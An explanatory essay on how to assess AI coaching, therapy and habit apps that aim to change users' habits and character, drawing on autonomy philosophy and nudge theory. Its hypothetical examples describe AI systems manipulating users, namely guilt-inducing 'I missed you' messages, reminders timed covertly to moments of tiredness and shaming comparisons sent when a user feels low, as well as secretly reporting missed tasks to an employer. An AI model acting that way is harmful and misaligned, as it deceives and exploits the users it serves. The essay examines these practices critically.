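# Judging AI systems built to change their users' habits and character

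## What these systems are and what an assessor must decide

A behaviour-change system is an AI system whose stated purpose is to lastingly change its user's habits, traits or character. Coaching agents, therapy chatbots and habit apps are all examples. Companies sell these systems to individuals, and to employers, schools and health insurers that provide them to their staff, pupils and members.

An employee who misses deadlines might ask a coaching app, paid for by her employer, to make her more conscientious. The app gives her a questionnaire, suggests a task each week, sends reminders and changes its approach according to how she responds. After three months she is more punctual, answers messages at night and thinks less of colleagues who don't. An assessor still has to decide whether the app is acceptable, and her being pleased with these changes would not settle that.

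Her request is realistic. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan for a trial of such an app. A largely scripted chatbot coaches healthy adults for ten weeks towards a personality change they have chosen, and the first option listed is becoming more conscientious.

### What counts, and what does not

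Almost any technology changes the people who use it. Calvo, Peters and colleagues point out in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* that platforms such as YouTube collect attention and sell it to advertisers, and that users of social media can develop a compulsion to keep checking it. That compulsion is a by-product and not the platforms' advertised purpose, so they fall outside the definition, even though their influence may well exceed that of any coach. They promise users no particular change that an assessor could hold them to.

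General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are borderline cases. *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews technology for families, separates these assistants from apps built for mental health. This distinction works less well for uses than for products. Someone who asks an assistant once how to stop procrastinating gets advice, but someone who asks it to coach them for six months, lets it keep notes and reports to it every evening has set up a behaviour-change system. An employer who adds coaching instructions to a general model has also set one up. A workable test is whether someone has given the assistant the job of changing the user, and whether it continues that job from one conversation to the next. If the user alone set this up, the company behind the assistant may not know that its product is being used as a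 coach.

Coaching agents are meant to develop skills and traits, mostly at work. In October 2026 EZRA, the coaching arm of the staffing company Adecco, launched Loop, which gives managers a human coach and Cai, an AI partner that remembers their conversations, their priorities and the context of their organisation (EZRA, 2026). Therapy chatbots address distress and the patterns of thought and behaviour around it. Slingshot AI, for example, advertises its chatbot Ash on the App Store as offering long-term growth and a programme fitted to each person. Habit apps focus on daily routines. Google says its Health Coach, which left preview in May 2026, helps users build habits in fitness, nutrition, sleep and mindfulness, and gives no medical advice.

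Ash also shows that a company can describe the purpose of one product in different ways. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that Slingshot AI advertised Ash as "AI built for therapy" while denying in its terms and conditions that the tool was a provider of healthcare or mental health services. The company calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" in slides on the website of the US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. According to ClearHealthCosts (2026), it promised a "perfect program" for reaching the user's goals on Ash's site. An assessor should go by the strongest claim a user is likely to have seen, because that is the offer the user accepted.

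### The loop they share

These products cover different subjects but run the same loop. The system gets a goal from the user, measures the user's state, chooses a prompt or reply, observes the response and adapts. Health researchers call one well-studied version a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a programme that tries to offer the right help at the right moment. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* (Henry, Blay-Tofey and colleagues, 2025) defines it by six elements, which fit the employee's app as follows.

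| Element | Meaning | In the employee's case |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | She is more conscientious a year from now |
| Proximal outcome | A short-term goal that should lead there | She starts this week's report on Monday |
| Tailoring variable | Information that guides the choice of help | Her stress today, her calendar |
| Decision point | A moment at which the system may act | 8.30 each morning |
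| Decision rule | The link between information and action | If stress is high, suggest a smaller task |
| Intervention options | The things the system can do | A reminder, a question, a comparison with colleagues |

Finding out the user's goal can take some care. In PEACH, the user fills in a personality inventory, sees the resulting profile, picks one of nine directions of change and rates from 0 to 7 how much they want that change. With Google's coach, the user states goals in an opening conversation, and Google promises that they can change them at any time by telling the coach.

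*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), a four-week field study, illustrates the rest of the loop. Its 54 active participants, mostly young people at a university, received one message a day encouraging physical activity. Before each message, they reported their mood, stress and confidence, and wrote a few words about their situation. The software then picked one of four techniques: asking them to look back on recent activity, describing the benefits of a walk, describing the drawbacks of skipping it, or telling them that others in their group were meeting their goals. After reading the message, they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

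The researchers compared five ways of producing the message, and in two of them a contextual bandit chose the technique. A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trying options and tracking how well each one does, and a contextual bandit also takes into account the person's characteristics or current state. This one used Thompson sampling. For each technique, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how well that technique will work for this sort of person. It draws one value at random from each distribution, sends a message using the technique with the highest draw, and updates its estimates when the rating comes in. Techniques with good ratings are therefore chosen more and more often, while uncertain ones are still tried occasionally. In other versions a language model chose the technique, and in one of these it was also given the earlier messages and ratings.

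An assessor would want to know that this bandit pooled everybody's ratings and learned from nothing else. Because of the pooling, the message one person received depended partly on what other people had liked. Whether anyone went for a walk had no effect on what the bandit learned. The rating was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome actually wanted. Most adaptive systems need a proxy because a distal outcome usually arrives too late to learn from.

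Systems also vary in how much they measure. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 adaptive programmes, found that just over half relied only on users' own reports. Commercial products can collect much more. Google's coach can combine fitness and sleep data with nutrition, menstrual cycle, location, weather and, in the US, medical records that the user chooses to sync. More data will probably improve the advice, but the user will know less about what it is based on. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, Bhatia (2026) complained that the AI remembered too much and offered too little control over the data.

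### Habit, trait, value and character

A habit is a behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. People form habits by repeating an action in the same context until, according to *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building*, the cue alone triggers it. A trait is a broader, relatively stable pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour. Psychologists commonly group traits into the Big Five: neuroticism (or negative emotionality), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A value is something a person holds to be important, such as honesty or family. Character consists of the traits and values by which people judge one another and themselves.

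PEACH is designed to change a trait by changing habits. Every Sunday the user picks one of three suggested tasks, such as tidying part of the flat each day, and writes an if-then plan for the week, such as switching the phone to flight mode whenever work needs concentration. An app that looks like a habit tracker may therefore be meant to change a trait, so an assessor should ask what the habits are for.

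These questions are harder when an app changes traits or values rather than habits. A morning planning routine is confined to the morning, and the employee can drop it if she comes to regret it, though perhaps with some effort. If she becomes more conscientious, her partner and children will also live with the change, and nobody asked them about it. Traits are also harder to observe than walks or bedtimes, which is why Stieger and colleagues planned to collect ratings from at least three people close to each participant as well as from the participant. Values raise a further difficulty because she uses them to judge whether the change was good. If the app has altered her values, her later approval may be partly a result of that change.

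Somebody must also decide which directions of change a system offers. PEACH lets users raise or lower four of the Big Five traits, but it only lets them lower the fifth, negative emotionality, because the researchers refused on ethical grounds to help anyone raise it. That decision seems right, and it is a judgement about what sort of person it is good to be.

### User, operator and payer

PEACH will also help a user become less conscientious. An employee who frets over details and works every weekend might need to care less, and want to, but her employer seems unlikely to pay for that help.

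The user is the person whose habits or character are to change. The operator is the company or institution that designs, runs and tunes the system. The payer funds the user's access, and may be the user, an employer, an insurer or an advertiser. The same product can have different payers. An individual can subscribe to Google's health coach for $9.99 a month, but in *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, Google also pitched it to employers and health plans as an answer to their trouble getting people to engage with wellbeing programmes. An employer or health plan that pays for the coach also has a view on which habits matter.

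Workplace coaches can let that second party directly influence the goal. CoachHub, a coaching company, advertises that its agent AIMY will "align with company objectives". The coaching agent described in Perceptyx's *Personalized Coaching for Every Employee* draws on staff surveys, feedback from colleagues, training results, and the employee's own priorities. It has data on her "development areas" before their first conversation. The human resources department can also start a coaching campaign that lasts several weeks.

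It is not necessarily a problem when someone other than the user pays. Employers routinely pay for training, and people are often glad of it. An outside payer can also make a product safer. Common Sense Media gave much better risk ratings to Sonar and Alongside, two mental health apps that schools buy for their pupils, than to Wysa, which people download for themselves. The school apps rated better because they had people behind them, not because of their software. When testers simulated a crisis, a person phoned the test pupil's guardian within 15 minutes. Users who pay for their own app can't be sure that the operator shares their goal either, since a subscription business needs renewals and a user who has finished changing may cancel.

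### Legitimacy

An assessor must decide whether a system has legitimacy, meaning the standing to change its user. Legitimacy requires moral permission and answerability to the user. Someone must be obliged to give her reasons, stop when she tells them to, and put right what went wrong. A stranger on a train who corrects your posture lacks that standing, even if he is right.

A system can work very well without the user's consent to what it does. Suppose an employee's coaching app secretly reports every missed task to her manager. She might become extremely punctual once she began to suspect it, but she never agreed to surveillance when she signed up for coaching.

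Being lawful is not enough either. Two consumer apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing them. Their reported total of more than three million users got no warning and no referral to other care. A clinician who dropped patients like that would face malpractice suits and a licensing board. According to Common Sense Media, no such duty applied to the apps, so the people who had confided in them had no one to hold accountable.

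Popularity also proves little. Wysa, which accepts users from the age of 13, reports more than six million users in 105 countries, yet Common Sense Media rated it "Unacceptable" for teenagers. The rating leaves open whether an adult may reasonably choose Wysa. But an operator is not justified in counselling a 13-year-old whose crisis it cannot reliably handle, however many users it has.

In *Establishing ethical design principles for ‘Humanized’ generative AI bots in workplace coaching*, Passmore, Olafsson and colleagues propose seven principles for coaching bots, including accountability and consent that continues throughout the coaching instead of ending at sign-up. Both fit the idea of legitimacy well, but the paper's liability proposal fits it less well. It would divide responsibility for unintended harm among the designers, the owners of the intellectual property and the AI agent itself.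 The agent's share seems meaningless, because an employee cannot recover anything from a chatbot.

### Reading the evidence, and the order of the questions

A legitimate coach may still not work, so an assessor needs to know the terms used in trials. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the system, so the groups should differ at the start only by luck. A waiting-list control is a comparison group that gets the system later; in PEACH, this group waits four weeks and answers the same weekly questionnaires in the meantime. The standardised effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.2 means that the averages differ by one fifth of a standard deviation.

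Trial results come fairly late in the assessment, and for good reason. If the goal was never the employee's own, proof that the app works makes matters worse. For her case the questions run in this order:

1. Is the goal hers? She may have asked for conscientiousness because she wants it, or because a performance review left her little choice.
2. Do the methods respect her? A reminder she agreed to is one thing, and a comparison with colleagues meant to shame her is another.
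3. Has the operator's or the employer's goal taken the place of hers while the description of the app stayed the same?
4. What will the system learn to do to her, given what it measures and what it counts as success?
5. Did people like her change in trials, by how much, compared with whom, and did it last?
6. What must the operator and the employer do under the law and under professional codes?
7. Who will check the system after release, and who has the power to switch it off?

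## Testing whether the user's endorsement justifies the change

The employee asked to become more conscientious, and three months later she likes the result. Her app's operator would naturally cite both facts to justify the change. Endorsement is a user's considered approval of a goal, a method or a change in themselves, and it is the most obvious possible justification for changing somebody's character. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what sort of approval could justify such a change. They mostly wrote about addiction, upbringing and government policy, but their arguments apply to a coaching app with little adjustment.

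### Wanting to be different

People who ask for coaching usually want to change what they want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lose such a desire a second-order desire. For example, someone who wishes their urge to check their phone would go away has a second-order desire about a first-order one. Frankfurt thinks that only humans have second-order desires, and that this is an essential difference between persons and other creatures.

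A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and might sensibly make sure that he can't. Most users of an AI coach, unlike the physician, want the new desire to determine what they do. Frankfurt calls that a second-order volition. According to Pomona College class notes on his paper, he thinks people have free will when they are free to will what they want to will. An unwilling addict lacks this freedom because he takes the drug even though he regards the craving as a force that isn't his own. A person Frankfurt calls a "wanton" doesn't care which of his conflicting desires prevails, so he could use a habit app but couldn't endorse any change it made in him.

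The physician example is a warning for anyone designing a sign-up page. A user who says she would like to be more ambitious may only want to feel some of her old drive, without intending to give up her evenings to it. Designers can't tell whether she also wants to act on that drive from a rating of how much she wants the change, like the 0 to 7 scale in PEACH.

On Frankfurt's account, the employee's request seems sound because she wants her desire to be punctual to override her urge to put things off. But it is unclear why her second-order desires should settle the matter. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) points out that a person whose first-order and second-order desires conflict could just as well change the second-order one. The employee could accept being disorganised. Her wish to be tidy may also come from years of hearing that untidy people are failures. In that case,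 the wish needs checking as much as the habit does, and so does whatever standard she uses to check it, a problem philosophers call the regress objection.

### How she came to want it

One way to stop the regress is to look at where a desire came from. Gerald Dworkin proposed two conditions for autonomy, which Vice (1999) sets out and criticises in *Personal Autonomy*. Authenticity means that people identify with their desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence means that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". Identification produced by hypnosis would fail the second condition. Vice argues that the two conditions together are not enough. A coach that praises the employee every time she speaks well of punctuality has influenced how she reflects, as her parents did, and the word "alien" leaves open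 whether either influence violates procedural independence.

John Christman gave the idea a historical form in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to how it was developing. She must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or anything else that impairs her reflection. The employee's approval therefore counts only if she would still give it after learning what the app did. Suppose that, according to its logs, the app sent her comparisons with colleagues on evenings when she reported feeling low, because she complied more then. If she would have rejected the change on learning this, her present contentment doesn't make the change hers.

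This is the most useful of the philosophical accounts for an assessor because software, unlike an upbringing, leaves records, so an operator can show a user which messages it sent and why. But by the time she reads the log, the app has changed her, and she may accept a method that would have appalled her before she started using it. Christman himself, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), writes that it isn't clear whether attention to personal history escapes the objections to Frankfurt's view. The operator can avoid much of this problem by also describing the process before it begins, when the user can still judge it by her old standards.

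A different approach relies less on what the user approves of. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) contrasts accounts based on reflective endorsement, which tend to have trouble with manipulation, with accounts based on responsiveness to reasons. On a reasons-based account, an autonomous person can recognise the considerations that bear on an action and adjust to them. An assessor might ask whether the employee can leave a message unanswered when her child is ill. If she can't, something has gone wrong even if she is proud of her response times. However, these accounts need someone to decide which reasons are good ones, and an employer would readily take on that role.

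### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a simpler standard, that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, for example by moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, applies the standard to invented people. Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medication but forgets, and is very glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he had never started smoking. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad too. The standard is easy to apply to Luke and Ted, and it covers much of what habit apps do.

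Mary's case is harder. An automatic enrolment scheme puts her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with broad cover if the scheme had put her in that. Thomas, who is seriously ill, would follow his doctor's advice either to have an operation or to refuse it, depending on whether the doctor stressed what he could lose without it or with it. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't settle which outcome is better for either of them, because each will approve of whatever happens. He would then inquire directly into their welfare, or find out what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. The standard still rules out some nudges, such as one towards something Mary disliked.

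The economist Robert Sugden thinks this concedes too little. In his reply to Sunstein, he denies that a nudge swaps one settled preference for another. Thomas's judgement depends on context both before and after the nudge. Shortly before the operation, he might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. So the doctor can't use Thomas's own judgement to decide which context he ought to judge in. Thaler and Sunstein need some deeper, context-free preference for that, and Sugden sees no psychological basis for one. This matters for any operator that measures approval with a pop-up inside its own app, because users then answer in a context that the app has been shaping for three months.

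Sugden accepts the standard for people who admit to a problem of self-control, but doubts that there are as many as Sunstein supposes. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any issue "large or small", and that it opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools for restraining themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers offered a button that let gamblers lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. That weekly share is small, but it could become sizeable over a year. Sugden seems right to prefer what people do over what they say in surveys, and his approach suits behaviour-change systems because a user who sets a limit on herself tells the operator more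 than one who ticks a box.

Thaler and Sunstein have in mind the judgement a person would reach with full information, unlimited thinking power and no irrational habits of thought. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that this judgement can depend on which attitudes count as irrational. Someone pays £140 a month into a pension, though she could pay £200, because she cares little about her retired self. Her corrected self would welcome a push to £200 if heavy discounting of the future is irrational, but not if it's a permissible attitude. Economists and philosophers disagree about which it is. The same question arises daily in a coaching app. When a user puts off a task, somebody has to have decided whether that is procrastination or a preference for a free evening.

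Pettigrew adds that people must be glad that someone nudged them into a choice, not only glad of the choice itself. Some people would rather make their own mistakes, so a user may love her new habit and still resent how she got it.

### When the change alters the judge

Each of these accounts relies at some point on the user's own judgment of the change, but a successful change can alter the person making that judgment. Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* gives a stark example. A man is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he agrees. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he says he is happy that it did it. His second-order desires have changed along with his first-order ones, so he also approves of being someone who values parenthood. Asking him to reflect harder therefore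 won't settle whether the change was justified.

The philosopher L. A. Paul made parenthood the standard example of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have known without having it and also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys Paul's work. Someone deciding whether to have a child therefore can't work out beforehand how good it will be for them, and will judge it afterwards by values they don't yet have. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that Thaler and Sunstein's standard gives no unique answer for such experiences, since people might be happy either way.

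Most coaching is nothing like becoming a parent. The employee has had organised weeks before and knows organised people. Critics of Paul argue that this kind of partial experience, together with imagination, tells people a fair amount about what a change would be like. Getting sober after twenty years of drinking is a better candidate for a transformative experience, and so is losing or acquiring a religious faith. Still, love can transform people through small steps that are not transformative individually, such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner. A ten-week programme also proceeds by small steps, so a user can agree to every weekly task without agreeing to the change that the tasks produce together.

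Operators tend to offer testimonials to make up for what the user doesn't know. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that such evidence may not apply to the person relying on it. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman might put her own chance of finding it so at 50%. But if she plans to decline pain relief, and only 10% of mothers who decline it call childbirth miraculous, 50% is the wrong estimate for her. A shy user who reads praise from outgoing users has the same problem. She also won't see testimonials from people who gave up in the second week.

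#### What approval afterwards is worth

A user's approval is evidence that a change was good only to the extent that users would not approve of a bad one. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking a change is equally likely to have been good or bad for a user, and that 90% of users approve of good changes. If only 20% approve of bad ones, the user's approval raises the chance that the change was good to about 82%. If 80% approve of bad ones, because the app has taught them to like what it did, approval raises it only to about 53%. In that second case, disapproval would move the estimate further, down to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but complaints generally deserve more attention than praise when a system tends to produce approval.

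Users may also come to approve of a change without the app trying to win their approval. An adaptive preference is one that people form by fitting their wants to the options open to them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want other things. The employee may have come to enjoy answering messages at night because everyone on her team does it and refusing would hurt her, and a coach can't tell that from her satisfaction ratings.

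#### Learning to value something

Even if approval afterwards is weak evidence, counting only approval beforehand would rule out too much. A student may take a music course because she can't yet value the music as she hopes to. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people like her can act rationally, for what Callard calls proleptic reasons. They act partly on a motive they already have, such as wanting to please a teacher, and partly on a dim sense that there is something better to appreciate. The student knows that her grasp of the music's value is poor and works to improve it, unlike an ambitious person, who wants wealth or fame and already knows what is good about it.

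Callard's account allows for a father who asks a coach to help him enjoy the company of his small children. He can endorse trying to find a delight he has never felt, even though he can't yet fully endorse the delight itself. The account is open to abuse, since cults also tell their recruits that they'll see the value later. The father's case probably differs in that he does the learning himself. He tries things out, notices what he feels and can conclude that a particular approach, or the whole project, isn't for him. A coach should leave that judgement to the aspirant at each step, and leave him free to consult other guides.

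### Four patterns of endorsement

A natural improvement is to require approval both before and after a change. There are then four possible patterns.

**Yes before, yes after.** A smoker asks a habit app to help him quit, he quits, and he is glad.

A user may endorse a change before it happens and regret it afterward. For example, a manager asks a coach to make him more assertive. Six months later he interrupts people, his team avoids him, and he wishes he had never started.

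The employee asked for help with deadlines. If anyone had asked her beforehand, she would have refused to become a person who answers messages at night, but she now does so and approves of it.

Sometimes the user doesn't endorse the change either before or after it happens. For example, a health insurer enrols a customer in a walking programme that he doesn't want. He walks more because the reminders won't stop until he does, and he still objects.

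The accounts treat these four people as follows. The last column gives a proposal of Pettigrew's.

| Case | Second-order desires | History of the change | As judged by themselves | Weighted selves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Acceptable | Acceptable if he has no objection on learning how it worked | Acceptable | Usually acceptable |
| Manager | Acceptable when he asked, unacceptable now | Unacceptable if he rejects how it came about | Unacceptable | Depends how much worse he now thinks his life is |
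| Employee, night messages | Unacceptable then, acceptable now | Depends on her reaction to the logs | Acceptable | Acceptable if her later self values it enough |
| Insurer's customer | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Normally unacceptable |

Pettigrew treats a person as a series of selves with different values, who must decide together. Each self scores a possible life, and the self making the decision takes a weighted average. It may give itself more weight than the others, but it must give some weight to every self whose values aren't morally abhorrent. A nudge is legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after the person is nudged.

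His arithmetic shows a problem with double approval. Suppose a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting leaves him rating his life much lower. With a weight of three quarters on the present self and one quarter on the future one, parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, below the 120 for staying as he is. A coach could do the same to a client by raising her standards. She wanted to become exacting and would never go back to being sloppy, but nothing she does pleases her any more. An assessor who asked only whether she preferred her new self would miss her dissatisfaction.

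The same method too easily justifies changes that a user would have refused. Pettigrew imagines a person who values the childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With a weight of ¾ on the present self and ¼ on the future self, parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38 against 12 for the childless life, and Pettigrew accepts that a government may nudge this person to adopt. Any weight on the future self above one thirtieth would still favor parenthood. Anyone who can make the future self delighted enough can therefore override almost anything the present self wants. That may be tolerable when a person is deciding for himself, but it is a poor rule for a company that makes money by delighting its users and has to guess both the scores and the weights.

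For behaviour-change systems, a user's refusal beforehand should normally be decisive. Operators will be most tempted to defend the employee's case, but her present approval should not excuse it. Someone should have asked for her consent when the app first moved beyond deadlines. The manager's case is different because he consented, and the coach did nothing wrong by helping him. He is owed help in changing back, because answerability, the other half of legitimacy, continues after consent.

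### When endorsement is not enough

A woman with an eating disorder asks a habit app to help her lose weight. She has wanted this for years, can explain why, and will approve if the app works. She may easily pass on Frankfurt's account, because she wants her desire for thinness to override her hunger. Under Thaler and Sunstein's idealised standard, her illness could count as a distortion and exclude her, but only if someone recognises that she is ill. Philosophers often also require competence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as including rational thought, self-control and freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception.

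A user's capacity to endorse a change depends on the goal. A woman with an eating disorder may be perfectly able to decide to learn Spanish or go to bed earlier. An app that refused everyone with a mental illness would insult them and drive people to conceal their diagnoses. But when a user wants to lose weight, the app should ask about her current weight, past eating disorders and how she would feel about stopping at a healthy weight. If the answers are alarming, the app should decline that goal and direct her to a clinician, even if she is sincere, because a sincere wish to starve is part of the illness.

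Social pressure is harder to screen for, because everybody's goals have social origins. Some philosophers require "substantive independence", meaning that a person isn't autonomous if other people constrained her when she formed her plans. Their opponents reply that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the philosopher approves of, since a nun who freely took a vow of obedience wouldn't count as autonomous. It seems better to ask what would happen to the person if she refused than to judge the content of her goal. If the employee can decline the coach and keep her job, her manager and her prospects, then her wish to please her employer is just one of her reasons. But her agreement is very weak evidence of what she wants if declining would count against her in her next performance review.

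Parents and teachers may shape children's characters without their prior consent because children can't yet give the kind of endorsement that adults can. A 14-year-old comes close enough that her refusal should count heavily, but her agreement isn't enough to justify the change. A parent's agreement isn't fully reliable either, since parents may want a quieter child, and schools may want a more compliant one. The adult she will become also has an interest, so a system for minors should keep to goals, such as sleeping enough or being able to start homework, that she is likely to be glad of later whatever else she comes to value. It should not try to reshape her ambitions or her faith.

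Some goals are the user's own and still wrong to help with. A landlord might ask a coach to rid him of the guilt he feels when he evicts families illegally. He endorses the change beforehand, will enjoy it afterwards, and would be happy to read the logs. Accounts like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's don't rule out his request, because they place no limits on what a person may want and were only meant to establish whether the desire is his. Other people's claims must be considered separately, and the user can't waive them by endorsing the change.

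### Whether a change can be justified without it

Addiction is the strongest case for changing someone without their endorsement. A heavy drinker says he is happy as he is. A paternalist will reply that alcohol has damaged the judgement he is using, so an AI coach shouldn't have to wait for his approval. If the coach quietly steered him towards drinking less, he might well thank it in a year. In a milder example from Sunstein, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings changes his mind. Afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Few people would say the warnings wronged him.

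But Jonathan's warnings openly gave him a true and relevant reason, and he was also a danger to others. The drinker's coach would have to hide its aim. Many drinkers also don't fit the paternalist's description. Those who resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict already want to stop, so helping them carries out their wishes. They can also bind themselves in advance. In Pettigrew's example, someone who wants five minutes on social media knows that once logged on he'll want thirty, so he installs an app that cuts him off. This takes an option away from his later self, which Pettigrew considers a real problem for theories of autonomy. The problem is smaller if the restriction is short and he chose it himself.

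Some drinkers have never wanted to stop. Addiction may weaken such a drinker's control over drinking while leaving him able to run the rest of his life, so it doesn't give anyone a general right to improve him. Even if someone may override him, an app company is an odd choice. Courts and hospitals that treat people against their will must give reasons and hear appeals. A company that overrode its customers would be deciding which of them were too ill to disagree with it, and it would have a financial interest in the decision because it charges for the treatment.

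Emergencies are an exception. An app can summon help for a suicidal user without her approval at that moment, because the aim is to protect her, not to change who she is. A private operator still needs a competent adult's endorsement to justify making a lasting change to that adult's habits or character for their own good.

### What to ask the user

An assessor can turn this into a procedure and check whether the operator follows it. The questions below take perhaps fifteen minutes at the start and about as long at the end.

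| When | Question | Answer that should halt or narrow the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before coaching starts | What do you want to be different, and how would someone else notice? | Nothing more definite than "being my best self" |
| Before coaching starts | What should stay as it is? | The change can't be made without touching it |
| Before coaching starts | Would you want this if your employer, family and friends never found out? What would it cost you to say no? | She wouldn't want it, or couldn't safely refuse |
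| Before coaching starts | These are the methods, this is who pays, and this is what they hope to gain. Do you object to anything? | Any objection removes that method |
| Whenever the goal widens or a method is new | You asked for this. Do you want that as well? | No, or no reply |
| After two weeks without the system | Here is what you wrote at the start. Did you get it, and what else has changed? | She objects to a change, or would have refused it at the start |
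| After two weeks without the system | Here is what the system did to bring this about. Do you mind? | Yes |

The opening questions must come before the app has profiled the user or told her what people like her usually choose, since otherwise the operator may already have influenced her answers. The operator should keep her answers in her own words. Because of Sugden's criticism, she should judge the change at least once in a setting that the app didn't arrange, which is the purpose of the two-week break. It would also help if someone with no stake in whether she renews asked her the questions.

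A user who wants to change a habit need only name the behaviour and the situation. For a trait, she needs to give examples, because "more conscientious" might mean answering letters, keeping promises or working on Sundays, and she may want only some of these. Her endorsement covers whatever she would have expected from the description she agreed to. The employee's request, for example, covers punctuality but not contempt for relaxed colleagues. Each change to a value needs a separate request, and someone aspiring to a value she can't yet describe should have more frequent chances to reconsider, perhaps monthly.

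Withdrawing an endorsement should be much easier than giving one. A user who says "stop" has withdrawn, whatever her reasons and however close she is to her goal. If she objects only to the comparisons with colleagues, she has withdrawn her endorsement of that method but kept the goal. If she ignores the coach for a couple of weeks, it should pause and ask whether she still wants the coaching, because silence doesn't renew her endorsement. Calvo and colleagues treat remarks such as "I can't help it" and "I use it more than I'd like to" as signs that behaviour isn't fully autonomous. A coach that receives such a remark should check at once whether the user wants to carry on, even if her usage is rising.

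A lapse doesn't mean the user has withdrawn his endorsement. A smoker who buys a packet on Friday hasn't changed his mind about quitting, and he'd be annoyed if the app dropped him for it. The case is harder if he messages the app at midnight, telling it to leave him alone so that he can smoke. If he had decided when calmer that such messages should count only if he repeats them in the morning, the app may hold him to that overnight, but not for a month. Unless he has given it such an instruction, the app should leave him alone when he asks.

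## Judging the methods used to change people

The smoker who told his app in advance to disregard his midnight messages chose a method as well as a goal. Most users choose only the goal and leave the methods to the operator, but that doesn't give the operator permission to use any method that works. Someone who asks a friend to help her get fit hasn't agreed to let him hide her car keys to make her walk.

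Suppose the employee's coaching app uses five common techniques:

- She writes an if-then plan: if it is Monday and she has just sat down at her desk, she opens the report before her email.
- The app reminds her of the plan at 8.30.
- It counts the days in a row on which she has finished her task, and at nine in the evening it warns her that she is about to lose a streak of 41 days.
- When she ignores the app for a week, its chatbot writes that it has missed her and is sad to see her giving up on herself.
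- She arranges in advance for the app to give £20 of her money to charity whenever she hands in a report late. Economists call this a commitment device, meaning an arrangement by which people make it costly to abandon their own plans.

Most people would probably accept the plan and the reminder and dislike the chatbot's message. Opinions about the streak and the forfeit would vary more. Philosophers who have tried to define manipulation disagree about which of these techniques are wrong, and why.

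### What makes an influence manipulative

Manipulation usually falls between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentional, hidden influence on people's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as hidden if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by examining her own decision.

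Lying is one way to manipulate someone. For example, a man who wants his partner to clean the house can pretend that her mother is coming to visit. Covert flattery is also manipulative, and so is wording that exploits a known bias. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people reflect, but they think putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be right if it does enough good.

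By this standard the if-then plan, the forfeit and a reminder at an hour the employee picked are all fine, because she chose them herself. If the app learns that she gives in most easily when she is tired, and moves the reminder to those moments without telling her, the reminder becomes a hidden influence. The chatbot's message is manipulative if it leaves her believing that someone missed her. The streak is harder to judge. She may not know that the operator chose it because people mind losing things more than they enjoy gaining them. But she can see the counter and can tell that she is working late to protect it, so it probably isn't manipulation in this sense, even if she resents it.

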